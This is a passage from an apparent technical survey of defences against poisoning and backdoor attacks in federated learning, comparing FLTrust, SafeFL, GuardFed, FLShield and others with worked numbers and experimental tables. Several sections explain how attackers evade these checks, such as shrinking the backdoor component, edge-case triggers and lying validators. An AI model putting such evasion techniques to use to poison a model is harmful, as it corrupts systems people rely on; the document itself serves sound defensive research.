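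The noise also blurs the reference update and so lowers the cosines of honest updates. This would hurt Zeno++ more than FLTrust, as a shift in the inputs does. Xie and colleagues did not test the effect, since their server's images were clean. It is also unclear how to add noise to a sentence without making the sentence useless.

Their other suggestion is a validation set from a trusted third party. They give no example, but a medical registry or a regulator could play this role. It could keep the examples secret from the participants, which a public dataset cannot offer. The third party would still need relevant data from somewhere, and everyone would have to agree on whom to trust. (Some operators now avoid the search by generating text that imitates their users', as Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes for Gboard.)

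### Data kept from an earlier stage of training

Many companies now train a model centrally first and use federated learning only to adapt it, so they already have clean data for the task. For example, Google had substitute data on its servers for Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that expands a selection to cover a whole address or phone number. According to Google Research's *Predicting Text Selections with Federated Learning*, federated training on users' own selections improved accuracy by up to 20 per cent on some types of text. The substitute data were therefore good enough to build a working feature, but noticeably different from what users actually select.

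*Federated Art Chase*, which Vasileios Perifanis and Nikolaos Pavlidis wrote for a summer school in Paris in October 2026, tests this kind of root dataset directly. The task is to recognise sketches of ten things, such as circles, donuts, stars and T-shirts, from the public Quick, Draw! collection.

1. In the central stage, they took a small image network that others had already trained on photographs, and trained it further on 40,000 sketches. Its accuracy rose from 6.0 to 97.5 per cent.
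2. In the federated stage, ten clients with 1,015 to 1,890 sketches each adapted the model for 50 rounds. They trained only its last layer, 12,810 of about 971,000 parameters. The clients had uneven mixes of classes, and they held the sketches that the central model found hardest.
3. As FLTrust's root dataset, the server kept 1,000 sketches from the central stage, 100 of each class.

Malicious clients followed the training procedure but falsified their data. In the first attack, they relabelled all their circles as donuts. In the second, a backdoor, they added a pattern of 32 white pixels to the corner of a fifth of their training sketches and labelled those sketches as donuts. The table gives the malicious clients' share of the combined update and the attack success rate after 50 rounds. Without an attack, the model made the same mistakes in 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of cases.

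| Attack | Malicious clients | Their share, plain averaging | Their share, FLTrust | Success, plain averaging | Success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | 1 of 10 | 10% | 6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Flipped labels | 3 of 10 | 34% | 19% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Flipped labels | 5 of 10 | 50% | 40% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Flipped labels | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Backdoor | 1 of 10 | 10% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
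| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 34% | 18% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 50% | 27% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Backdoor | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Three malicious clients flipped labels more successfully than five because the three happened to hold 64 per cent of all the circles, while the five held 21 per cent. The experiment picked a new set of malicious clients each time.

FLTrust roughly halved the weight of the backdoor clients, yet their success rate fell by a factor of 8 to 12. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute the rest of the drop to rescaling, which kept malicious updates from entering at full magnitude. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising when training ended, from 3.0 to 4.0 per cent over the last ten rounds, so FLTrust slowed the attack but did not stop it. When all ten clients were malicious, the clean root dataset made almost no difference.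 Four-fifths of each client's data were still clean, so their updates agreed with the reference well enough to receive positive trust scores, and there were no honest clients to outweigh them.

Accuracy on ordinary sketches stayed within 0.2 points of its level without an attack, except when every client was malicious. However, the test sketches came from the same collection as those used in the central stage, which favours a root dataset from that stage. The federated stage was meant to learn from the clients' harder sketches, but the results on those cover only plain averaging, which raised accuracy on the clients' training data from 90.3 to 91.5 per cent. It is unknown whether FLTrust kept that gain. Each result also comes from a single run, against attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

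The model has already learned the training data the server kept, so it makes few mistakes on them, and those few largely determine the reference update. The reference was still good enough in this experiment, with honest clients scoring about 0.4, but a larger network that had memorised its training data might produce a much poorer one. A server can avoid the problem by setting aside examples before the central stage begins.

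### When nobody can simply label a hundred examples

Cao and colleagues' digit example works because anyone can label a digit. In other fields the label is the scarce part.

Labelling an electrocardiogram takes a cardiologist. The server in the heart experiment avoided that work only because a public collection with diagnoses existed. A small random sample will also usually miss rare conditions. The server could deliberately include some cases, but it would have to get them from hospitals, which are the clients.

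For a bank, the label on a loan is whether the borrower repaid it. An employee cannot determine this from the application, and it may take years to find out. A bank that coordinates the training could use its own past loans, but the other banks would then have to accept its customers as the standard, and a bank that lends to a different sort of borrower would lose influence over the model. The same problem arises in drug discovery, another of Cao and colleagues' examples of federated learning in use, where a new label may require a laboratory experiment.

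Private messages need no manual labelling, because the next word is the label, but they are hard to collect because people choose what to share. Employees who know that their company will keep what they type will not write what they would to a spouse or a doctor, so the server most lacks the private text that made federated learning necessary.

### What if the root dataset is poisoned?

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if the root dataset contains poisoned examples, which could come from the internet or from an insider. They did not test this. They advise having employees create and label the examples, since so few are needed.

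A simplified calculation shows how the damage would grow with the share of poisoned root examples. Suppose honest training pulls the model in one direction and the attack pulls it at right angles to that. With a clean root dataset, a purely malicious update has a cosine of zero and gets no weight. If a share p of the root examples is poisoned and every example pulls equally hard, the reference update points along (1 − p, p), and the malicious update gets p/(1 − p) times the weight of an honest one. With 10 poisoned examples in 100, that is one ninth, and a clear majority of honest clients would still outweigh the attackers.

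But once the model has learned the clean examples, their pull weakens, while the poisoned ones still produce large errors. If the pull of the clean examples falls to a tenth, the reference points along (0.09, 0.1), and the malicious update gets 1.1 times the weight of an honest one. Ten bad examples would then have about as much influence as fifty did at the start. The model's accuracy on ordinary inputs need not change, so the server might not notice.

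An insider could skew the server's data without using false labels. Adding 125 correctly labelled images of the digit 1 to a balanced set of 100 digits raises the share of ones to 60 per cent. At that level of bias, attacks by a fifth of the clients ruined FLTrust's model on three of its six test datasets. Counting the images in each class would reveal the skew, though checking them one by one would not. A count would still miss a skew within a class, such as sevens all written by one person.

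Random errors are probably much less dangerous, because they don't help any particular attacker. In the CIFAR-100 test described earlier, noise on 5 per cent of the root images did little harm to the method that turns updates towards the reference.

Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust, so that examples labelled by employees, say, count for more than examples from the web. This would limit the influence of a poisoned web page. It would do little against an insider with access to the most trusted part, though such an insider might be able to alter the model directly.

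## Can generated data or the clients themselves replace the server's dataset?

A server that cannot collect even a hundred clean examples can reconstruct examples from the training run, generate them with an image model or a statistical model, ask clients to run the tests on their own data, or do without test data. Most of these options again rely on a majority of clients being honest, an assumption a root dataset was meant to replace.

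### Examples rebuilt from the training run

SafeFL, the method of Dou and colleagues, uses the global models from early training to generate data. For example, the server can look at how the model changed between round 3 and round 18, then search for a small set of examples that would push a model along the same path.

1. For the first 25 rounds, the server sorts the clients' models into clusters of similar ones, averages only the largest cluster, and stores each resulting global model.
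2. It creates 100 synthetic examples. It then picks one of the stored models at random, trains it on these examples for 15 steps, and measures how far the result is from the model it stored 15 rounds later.
3. It changes the examples themselves, both the pixels and the labels, to shorten that distance. It repeats steps 2 and 3 5,000 times.
4. From then on, it measures the loss of every client's model on the finished examples.

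The examples do not have to look like the clients' images. They only have to give malicious models a higher loss than honest ones.

Dou and colleagues tried two ways of using the losses. The median rule, described earlier, accepts only the half of clients with the lowest losses. The clustering rule groups similar losses and accepts the largest group. The paper's figures for the median rule are inconsistent with how it works. With no malicious clients, it should wrongly flag about half of the honest ones, but the paper reports that it classified 94 per cent of clients correctly on CIFAR-10.

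The clustering rule has no such problem. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, it classified 95 to 100 per cent of clients correctly under six attacks on CIFAR-10. FLTrust classified 70 to 88 per cent correctly, if every client with a positive trust score counts as accepted. A server that accepted everyone would get 70 per cent right. In one of the attacks, some malicious clients attacked the trimmed mean while others planted a backdoor. Under this attack, SafeFL's final model had an accuracy of 0.83 and an attack success rate of 0.03, compared with 0.77 and 0.20 for FLTrust. Detection accuracy under the same attack was 0.72 with 10 synthetic examples and 0.98 with 150.

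### What if the early rounds were poisoned?

During the first 25 rounds the server has no examples to test with, so it relies on the largest cluster being honest. SafeFL coped with up to 40 per cent malicious clients, even though they attacked from the first round. But the result depends heavily on the clustering algorithm used at this stage. When Dou and colleagues replaced SafeFL's K-means with mean-shift, another standard algorithm, and changed nothing else, detection accuracy fell to between 0.72 and 0.83, not much better than accepting every client.

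An attacker could target this stage. Suppose the honest clients' data are uneven and K-means splits 70 honest clients into three clusters of 23 or 24. Thirty malicious clients that send nearly identical models would then form the largest cluster. The stored models would reflect the attack, and the server would build examples on which malicious models have a low loss and honest ones a high loss. Because the server builds the examples only once, after 25 of 1,500 rounds, the test would stay corrupted for the rest of training. None of the eleven attacks in the paper was designed to do this.

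SafeFL also faces the privacy objection raised against root datasets. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that storing many global models may expose information about the clients' data. They suggest that clients add noise to their models, but at the noise level they describe, the accuracy of plain averaging fell from 0.85 to 0.70 even without an attack.

### Do generated images work as well as real ones?

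A server can also use an image generator to make validation pictures of each class. *Federated Learning Client Pruning for Noisy Labels* (Morafah, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tests a defence called ClipFL with both real and generated validation images. ClipFL is meant for careless rather than malicious clients. In the experiments, half of the 100 clients had wrong labels on 50 or 80 per cent of their images, and ten clients took part in each round.

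For 80 rounds, the server tested each participating client's model on validation images and averaged the five most accurate models. It then dropped the 50 clients that had missed the top five most often and trained for 40 more rounds with the others. The real validation set had 5,000 images from the same dataset as the clients' images. The generated set had 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, with equal numbers for each class. The table shows the final model's accuracy in four of the eight settings.

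| Dataset | Wrong labels at bad clients | Plain averaging | ClipFL, real images | ClipFL, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 50% | 55.6% | 69.4% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 80% | 42.2% | 59.1% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 80% | 34.6% | 48.3% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | 80% | 31.4% | 37.0% | 36.4% |

Generated images were worse than real ones in every setting, but only by 0.26 to 0.65 points, while validation with real images added 1 to 17 points. The server only has to rank the clients, and imperfect images can still show that one model recognises frogs better than another.

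Three things made the test easy. Random wrong labels lower a model's accuracy on almost any images, whereas an attacker can try to keep the model's accuracy high. CIFAR's classes are everyday things such as cats and lorries, which image generators have seen in many pictures, and a rare tumour would be much harder to generate. The generated set was also twice the size of the real one, which may have hidden part of the difference.

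### Scoring clients by their uncertainty

*SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, WACV 2026) uses generated images to defend against malicious clients. The researchers used ChatGPT to help write prompts for Stable Diffusion, which produced 14,523 images for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for a set of 525 bird species. They chose unrealistic styles, such as bold brushstrokes, because they expected models from honest clients to respond to them steadily and models from malicious clients erratically.

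1. The server draws a sample of the images, balanced across classes, and runs every client's model on it.
2. For each image, it computes the entropy of the model's answer, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each class. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain and about 2.3 if it spreads its answer evenly over ten classes. The client's score is the average.
3. It accepts the clients whose scores lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles of that round's scores, and averages their models.
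4. It sends the new global model only to the accepted clients. The others keep training their old models, or receive a version with some noise added.

The server tests the clients on the images but sets the pass mark from their own scores, which loses much of the benefit of having outside data. It rejects about 60 per cent of the clients in every round, even if all of them are honest.

The rule also does not explain the paper's results. Alharbi and colleagues write that four of their five attacks raise a model's entropy. Suppose four of ten clients are malicious and have higher entropy than the six honest clients. The band between the percentiles contains the fourth to seventh clients in order of entropy, so it includes three honest clients and one malicious one. If six are malicious, it includes one honest client and three malicious ones. Yet the paper reports that the method caught every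 malicious client when 40 per cent were malicious and stayed robust at 60 per cent. The band excludes all six malicious clients only if three have lower entropy than the honest clients and three have higher.

In the experiments on CIFAR-10, real held-out images gave slightly better accuracy than generated ones. When client data were uneven, a class-balanced set of generated images gave higher accuracy and fewer successful backdoors than an unbalanced set. When client data were IID, class balance made no difference.

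Backdoors were harder to stop when the clients' data were more uneven. In the paper's appendix, Alharbi and colleagues tested A3FL, a backdoor attack that keeps adjusting its trigger to the current global model. The attack's success rate stayed below 0.2 when 20 per cent of clients were malicious, but reached about 0.4 at 40 per cent and 0.6 at 60 per cent. The generated images do not contain the attacker's trigger, so the server can detect the backdoor only through its side effects.

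### Stretching a few real rows

Many federated learning tasks use tables instead of images. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) starts with real rows equal to 1 per cent of the training data and generates another 4 per cent with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that treats each column's distribution separately from the relationships between columns.

1. In each column, the server replaces every value with its rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. For example, an age of 40 becomes 0.7 if 70 per cent of the people in the table are 40 or younger.
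2. It converts each fraction into the matching point on a bell curve. For 0.7 that is 0.52.
3. It measures how the converted columns vary together.
4. It draws new rows of bell-curve values that vary together in the same way, and converts them back. A drawn value of 0.52 becomes an age of 40 again.

The generated rows keep each column's distribution and the correlations between pairs of columns, so any skew in the real rows carries over. They don't add information about anything the real rows lack. For example, if no nurse appears in the real rows, none will appear in the generated rows.

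Li and colleagues defend against attackers who want the model to be unfair as well as inaccurate. Their two datasets are COMPAS, where the model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and Adult, where it predicts income. The server trains a reference model on the real and generated rows, weighted so that race or sex is unrelated to the outcome. Each client's trust score is

max(c, 0) × e^(−τF),

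where c is the cosine between the client's update and the server's, as in FLTrust, and τ sets the weight given to fairness. F measures unfairness. Among people whose true outcome is positive, it is the difference between two groups (such as men and women) in how often the client's model predicts a positive outcome. With a cosine of 0.4, a difference of 0.2 and τ = 5, the trust score is 0.4 × e⁻¹, or about 0.15. The server averages all updates whose scores exceed a fixed threshold.

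In the hardest test, client data were uneven, and 20 per cent of the clients were malicious. Some of the malicious clients flipped the race or sex recorded in their data, and the rest sent updates designed to reduce accuracy.

| Method | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS unfairness | Adult accuracy | Adult unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.6% | Not meaningful | 78.3% | Not meaningful |
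| FLTrust | 63.2% | 0.217 | 81.7% | 0.220 |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 0.055 | 82.6% | 0.015 |

Li and colleagues disregard unfairness scores for models with poor accuracy, because a model that guesses treats everyone alike. GuardFed's accuracy advantage is small. Most of its fairness advantage probably comes from the fairness term in its trust score, which FLTrust lacks, rather than from the generated rows.

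In a separate test, accuracy and fairness both improved as the server's data grew from 1 per cent, all of it real, to 10 per cent. Under the same attack on Adult, increasing the server's data from 4 to 10 per cent reduced unfairness from about 0.07 to 0.01. More rows from the same copula can help because they make the reference update less noisy. GuardFed still needs a clean real sample, but a smaller one.

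### Clients as validators

The clients' data are the most representative test data available, so the server could ask clients to test each other's updates. But Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that a client may be able to reconstruct another client's private data from that client's update, and that a malicious client can lie about the results.

To protect privacy, the server sends out only blends of several updates. In small systems, it makes one blend per client, mixing that client's update with others that point in a similar direction. In larger systems, it clusters the updates and averages each cluster. Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from the blends and recovered nothing that resembled the originals.

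The testing then works as follows.

1. For each blend, the server picks some clients at random as validators.
2. For each class, a validator measures how much the blend lowers the loss on its own examples of that class, compared with the previous global model. This is the *loss impact per class*. The validator leaves a class blank if it has too few examples.
3. The server estimates the missing values and discards reports that differ too much from the rest.
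4. It averages the remaining reports and scores each blend by its worst class.
5. It accepts the best-scoring half of the blends, limits the length of the client updates that belong to them, and averages these updates.

Scoring by the worst class exposes attacks on a single class. Suppose one blend lowers the loss by 0.05 on all ten digits, while another lowers it by 0.13 on nine digits and raises it by 0.60 on fives. The second blend has the larger average reduction in loss, 0.057, but ranks below the first because its worst-class score is −0.60.

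Reporting a separate loss for each class also makes honest validators agree. A validator with mostly fives and one with mostly ones would report very different overall losses for the same blend, but they should report similar losses for fives. Kabir and colleagues checked this on Fashion-MNIST, with half of each client's images from one class. The average distance between two validators' reports was 0.0126 if they had the same main class and 0.0128 if they had different ones. Because honest reports agree, the server can treat an unusual one as a lie.

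When 40 per cent of clients were malicious but reported honestly when chosen as validators, FLShield did almost as well as a server that removed every malicious update. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent. LOAN is a dataset of loan records. In the backdoor attack, each malicious client planted only part of the trigger.

| Attack and dataset | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLShield, one blend per client | FLShield, clusters | Perfect removal |
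|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, Fashion-MNIST | 36.0 | 21.0 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| Flipped labels, CIFAR-10 | 42.1 | 35.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Flipped labels, LOAN | 52.1 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Backdoor, Fashion-MNIST | 56.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 66.3 | 20.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

### How lying validators are caught

A lying validator must make its report false enough to move a bad blend into the accepted half, but close enough to the honest reports to pass the outlier filter. Kabir and colleagues tested two kinds of attacker, both of which knew the defence and could estimate what honest validators would report. One kind searched for the report that best met both requirements. The other started from the true results and changed them as little as possible. FLShield failed against these attacks without the outlier filter, but with it they had little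 effect in most tests.

The exception was the backdoor on CIFAR-10 when the server used clusters, where the second kind of attacker reduced the server's detection rates for both malicious and honest updates by about 10 per cent. Backdoored blends already score almost as well as honest ones, so a small lie is enough to change the ranking. Lying validators therefore help an attacker most when its updates are already hard to detect.

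The filter also assumes that most validators are honest, which is not guaranteed in every round even if most clients are. If 40 per cent of a large pool is malicious and the server picks ten validators at random, malicious clients form a majority of the validators about 17 per cent of the time, or about 6 per cent with 50 validators. If 20 per cent of the pool is malicious, the risk with ten validators is below 1 per cent.

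### Voting on the combined model

In BaFFLe, an earlier method, the server combines the updates as usual, and a group of clients test the new global model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. If enough of them object, the server discards the round. The voters see only the global model, which they would receive anyway.

The number of objections required determines how many liars the vote can withstand. Suppose at most three of ten voters lie. If it takes four objections to discard a round, the liars cannot block honest rounds by themselves. But if all three liars vote to accept a poisoned model, four of the seven honest voters must notice the problem. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but makes it easier for poisoned models to get through.

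Kabir and colleagues also point out that training can stop if every round contains a malicious update, because every combined model may then fail the vote. With ten clients in each round, about 90 per cent of rounds have no malicious clients if 1 per cent of all clients are malicious, but fewer than 1 per cent of rounds have none if 40 per cent are malicious. Voting on the combined model therefore suits systems in which attacks are rare.

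### No test data at all

The simplest alternative is to improve the rules that compare clients with one another. In FoundationFL, the method mentioned earlier from Fang and colleagues' 2025 paper, the server chooses a client update that is far from the extremes of the group and adds copies of it to the pool before taking the median or trimmed mean.

Suppose seven honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for some parameter, and three malicious clients send −5. The median of all ten values is 0.25, while the median of the honest values is 0.4. If the server adds five copies of an update with the value 0.4, the attackers' share of the pool falls from 30 to 20 per cent, and the median of the 15 values is 0.4.

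If the server copies a malicious update instead, the three malicious clients' updates and the five copies make up 8 of the 15 values, a majority, so the attacker decides the median. A value of −5 is too extreme for the server to choose. But if the malicious clients send 0.1, which an honest client also sent, the server might copy one of their updates, and the median would be 0.1. These small shifts add up over many rounds.

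### What each route must trust

| Method | What the server tests on | What must be trusted | Needs an honest majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, for comparison | About 100 real examples | Whoever collected and labelled them | No |
| SafeFL | 100 examples rebuilt from early global models | The largest cluster of clients in the first 25 rounds | Yes |
| SD-CSFL | Stable Diffusion images | The image generator, and the clients with middling scores | In practice, yes |
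| GuardFed | A few real rows and four times as many generated ones | Whoever collected the real rows | No |
| FLShield | Data held by randomly chosen clients | Most of the validators | Yes |
| BaFFLe | Data held by the voting clients | Enough of the voters | Yes, among voters |
| FoundationFL | Nothing | The client whose update the server copies | Yes |

GuardFed is the only alternative in the table that keeps the main advantage of a root dataset, because it starts from one. Generated images could keep it too, if the server used them to judge updates by a fixed standard instead of by the clients' own scores. For example, a server could use labelled Stable Diffusion images as the root dataset for FLTrust. The small gap between real and generated images in the ClipFL experiment suggests that this might work for everyday objects. For specialised records such as medical scans, the server would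 first need a generator trained on similar records, so the problem of obtaining those records would remain.

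## Why do stealthy backdoors pass these checks?

Real, rebuilt and generated examples are all clean, so a score computed on them measures only how an update affects the model's behavior on clean examples. A well-made backdoor leaves that behavior unchanged.

### Splitting an update in two

We can treat a malicious update as the sum of two parts, t + b. The task part t improves the model on ordinary inputs, as an honest update does. The backdoor part b changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker chooses, such as images with a trigger pattern.

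The running example needs a third parameter to show this. Let the model be at (3, 4, 0), let the server's loss be ½(x₁² + x₂²), and let the third parameter affect only images with the trigger. The server's gradient is (3, 4, 0). A malicious client sends (3, 4, 5), which is the server's gradient plus a backdoor part of the same length. The table uses the same settings as before (γ = 0.1, ρ = 0.0005, λ = 1.5).

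| Measure | Exact gradient (3, 4, 0) | Honest, noisy (0, 5, 0) | Malicious (3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss (BANT) | 2.375 | 1.875 | 2.375 |
| Zeno's descent score | 2.36 | 1.86 | 2.35 |
| Cosine with the server's gradient (FLTrust) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Distance from the server's gradient (AFLGuard, limit 7.5) | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |

Adding b does not change the fall in loss, and Zeno's penalty for length is so small that the malicious update still ranks above the honest one from the noisy batch. The cosine and the distance do change, but only because b adds length at right angles to the server's gradient.

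FLTrust penalizes that extra length. If b is β times as long as t, it multiplies the trust score by 1/√(1 + β²), and rescaling then shrinks b by the same factor. The backdoor part therefore enters the model with β/(1 + β²) times the push of an honest client's whole update, which peaks at one half when β = 1. A patient attacker can instead choose β = 0.2, which lowers its trust score by only 2 per cent and still gives the backdoor 0.19 times an honest client's push in every round, in a direction that no honest client opposes.

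The server cannot treat every component orthogonal to its reference as suspicious, because honest updates consist mostly of such components. The honest clients in *Federated Art Chase* had an average cosine of about 0.4 with the reference, so about 84 per cent of an honest update's squared length was orthogonal to it. These components differ between honest clients and largely cancel in the average, whereas the backdoor components of colluding clients add up.

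In real networks, the same parameters process both ordinary and triggered inputs, so learning a trigger usually changes the model's answers on clean data slightly. Clean-data scores can detect backdoors only through that change.

### How often a rare input turns up

A trigger pattern that the attacker invented never occurs in clean data, so a larger root dataset will not contain it either. Some backdoors use natural but rare inputs instead, and a root dataset might include those by chance.

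Suppose one input in 1,000 is of the kind the attacker has chosen. A root dataset of 100 random examples then has a 9.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one. With 1,000 examples the chance is 63 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000.

Measuring accuracy on a small validation set can't reliably reveal a stealthy backdoor. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A backdoor that changes the model's answers on one input in 1,000 lowers its true accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Detecting that drop with a standard error half its size would take 360,000 examples.

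The server can compare two models much more accurately by testing both on the same examples, as Zeno and LFR do, because most of the sampling error then cancels. But if none of the examples is of the kind the attacker targets, the comparison doesn't measure the backdoor's effect. If one of them is, the loss can rise sharply. For example, if the model's probability for that image's correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the average loss over 100 examples rises by 0.022. The server therefore has a chance to notice the backdoor in about one case in ten.

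The server could also try to cover rare inputs deliberately, but it would have to cover every kind, because the attacker could choose any one of them. If the data consisted of 1,000 equally common kinds of input, a random sample would need about 7,500 examples on average to include them all.

### Edge-case backdoors

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built an attack on this weakness. They call a set of labelled examples "edge-case" if each input has a small but non-zero probability under the normal data distribution. They exclude inputs that could never occur because those are easier to detect.

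One backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck". CIFAR-10 has many planes, but none from that airline. An attack on handwritten digit recognition used sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, labelled as ones. Another poisoned a model that judges the mood of tweets, using admiring tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos labelled as negative.

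The backdoor formed with only 0.5 to 1 per cent of clients malicious, which is one or two of the 200 clients in the CIFAR-10 experiment. With fewer attackers it took longer to form, but it did form if training went on long enough.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack against five defences: a limit on the length of updates, Krum, Multi-Krum, a geometric median, and a little random noise added to the global model. A client that only falsified its data got past the length limit and the geometric median, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped it on CIFAR-10. A client that also kept its model close to the global one got past all five. Krum sometimes helped the attacker, because it may select the malicious model and ignore every honest one. Stronger noise suppressed the backdoor but lowered accuracy overall, most of all on the Southwest planes.

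None of the five defences uses server data, so these experiments don't directly test Zeno or FLTrust. But the attack is well suited to evading both methods, because a root dataset drawn from CIFAR-10 would contain no Southwest planes, whatever its size.

The edge-case backdoor was weaker when some honest clients held correctly labelled photographs of the same planes, although it was still fairly strong when they held half of the photographs. Wang and colleagues found backdoors easier to plant in wide networks than in narrow ones, which fits the splitting argument, since spare capacity leaves room for b. Shrinking the network to prevent this lowers accuracy on the main task.

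The same experiments suggest that stricter filtering can also exclude honest clients. In one, an honest client had 588 extra photographs of planes from another airline, WOW, all correctly labelled as planes. Krum rejected both this client and the attacker, and the global model did poorly on WOW planes. A server with ordinary CIFAR-10 images would also have trouble telling the two clients apart, because it would have no planes from either airline to test them on.

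### Is detection hard in principle?

Wang and colleagues also proved three results about backdoors in general, with ReLU networks (a standard type) in mind.

The theorem connects backdoors with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model's output wrong. Suppose that altering each of m targeted inputs by at most ε would make the model wrong on it. Then there is a change to the weights of a single layer, of size at most ε√m/ρ, that makes the model wrong on the unaltered inputs and leaves its outputs on all the clean examples unchanged. Here ρ measures how distinct the examples are at that layer. This is the extreme case of the splitting argument, because the update has no effect on the clean loss.

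The theorem requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are clean and targeted examples combined. A layer with 512 inputs cannot meet this condition for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, but it could for a root dataset of 100 examples. An attacker who knew those 100 examples could therefore, in principle, plant a backdoor without changing any score computed from the model's outputs on them, which is a good reason to keep them secret.

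Proposition 1 states that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network f gives the same output as a given function g on every input in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ. The proof turns a logic puzzle (3-SAT) into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the puzzle has a solution. So unless P = NP, no method can quickly settle the question for every possible network. A server's problem is easier in one way and harder in another:

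- It does not need exact equality. Every honest model differs from the truth on some inputs, and the proposition counts each of those mistakes as a backdoor.
- It does not have g. If it had a function that always gave the right answer, it would have no need to train a model.

The result also concerns the worst case, and networks built from logic puzzles may be much harder to check than networks trained on photographs.

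According to Proposition 2, a backdoor can occupy so small a region of the input space that a gradient-guided search will almost certainly miss it. The construction uses two single-neuron networks that differ only where the average of the n input values is at least ½. If each value is uniform between 0 and 1, a random input falls in that region exactly half of the time, so the proof's upper bound of e^(−n/2) on this probability is wrong.

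Moving the threshold from ½ to ¾ repairs the construction, because the probability is then at most e^(−n/8). For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, that is about 10⁻¹⁶⁷. The repaired version shows that some backdoors are invisible to anyone who only tries inputs and follows gradients. But a server also has the weights, and this neuron's weights are all positive, so the input (1, 1, …, 1) clearly gives the largest output. Edge-case backdoors escape notice for a different reason: anyone can find a photograph of a Southwest plane, but the server has no reason to look for one.

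### Why rescaling stops amplified backdoors

FLTrust held the scaled backdoor to a success rate of 3 per cent or less in its original 2021 tests. On CIFAR-10, the same attack succeeded on every targeted image under plain averaging and on 96 per cent of them under the median and the trimmed mean.

Rescaling undoes the amplification and leaves an ordinary backdoor attack by a fifth of the clients in every round, which FLTrust also withstood. The trust scores must have helped, or the attack must have been weak without amplification, and both are plausible. An attacker who relies on the length of its update has little reason to keep the update's direction close to an honest one, and a large β means a low trust score.

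An attacker benefits from not amplifying its updates, because b stays short, the updates receive nearly full trust, and the effect builds up over hundreds of rounds. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, compared the two strategies on an image network already trained to convergence on CIFAR-10, with the attacker controlling 10 of the 100 clients. In the amplified attack, the malicious clients took part in a single round. In the others, they sent unamplified updates whenever the server happened to select them, over 300 rounds. The table gives the average success rate in per cent over the last 30 rounds of the attack. A3FL is the attack mentioned earlier that adjusts its trigger to the current model.

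| Server's rule | Fixed trigger, one amplified round | Fixed trigger, repeated | Edge-case, repeated | A3FL, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4 | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 |
| Median | 49.8 | 59.5 | 50.7 | 98.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100.0 |
| Limit on update length | 0.0 | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| Krum | 75.8 | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 |

Of the defences in the table, a limit on update length is the closest to FLTrust's rescaling. It stopped the amplified attack completely but made little difference to the repeated ones. Krum worked against the repeated attacks but not the amplified one, because the amplified malicious updates lay close together and Krum selects updates with near neighbours.

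The benchmark has no results for FLTrust, Zeno or any other method that scores updates on clean task data. Dao and colleagues exclude such data from their threat model and list FLTrust's clean server data among the field's unrealistic assumptions. The table is therefore indirect evidence about these methods. It shows that limiting the length of updates achieves little by itself, but FLTrust also tests their direction.

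IBA, one of the attacks in the benchmark, would still partly work if a server removed every malicious update. It trains a small network to generate triggers that already tend to make the global model misclassify inputs. On CIFAR-10, these triggers succeeded up to 60 per cent of the time before any malicious client had sent an update.

### What independent tests of FLTrust found

Test results for FLTrust against unamplified backdoors vary widely. As described earlier, the backdoor success rate under FLTrust was 1.8 per cent in *Federated Art Chase*, with three malicious clients out of ten, but 20.2 per cent in Kabir and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10.

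The worst results come from *When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, 2026), where the models classify network traffic records as harmless or as one of several types of cyberattack. The attacker's trigger adds a fixed amount to some of a record's features, and the backdoored model then classifies the record as harmless. The experiments used ten clients, up to two of them malicious, and a server with at least 1,024 clean records that no client held. The success rates below are averages over six runs with a strong trigger.

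| Dataset | Plain averaging | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.33 | about 1.0 |
| NF-UNSW-NB15-v2 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Tusar and Sazid attribute the low figure for plain averaging on the second dataset to a model too poor to learn even the backdoor, so the figure does not show that plain averaging is safe.

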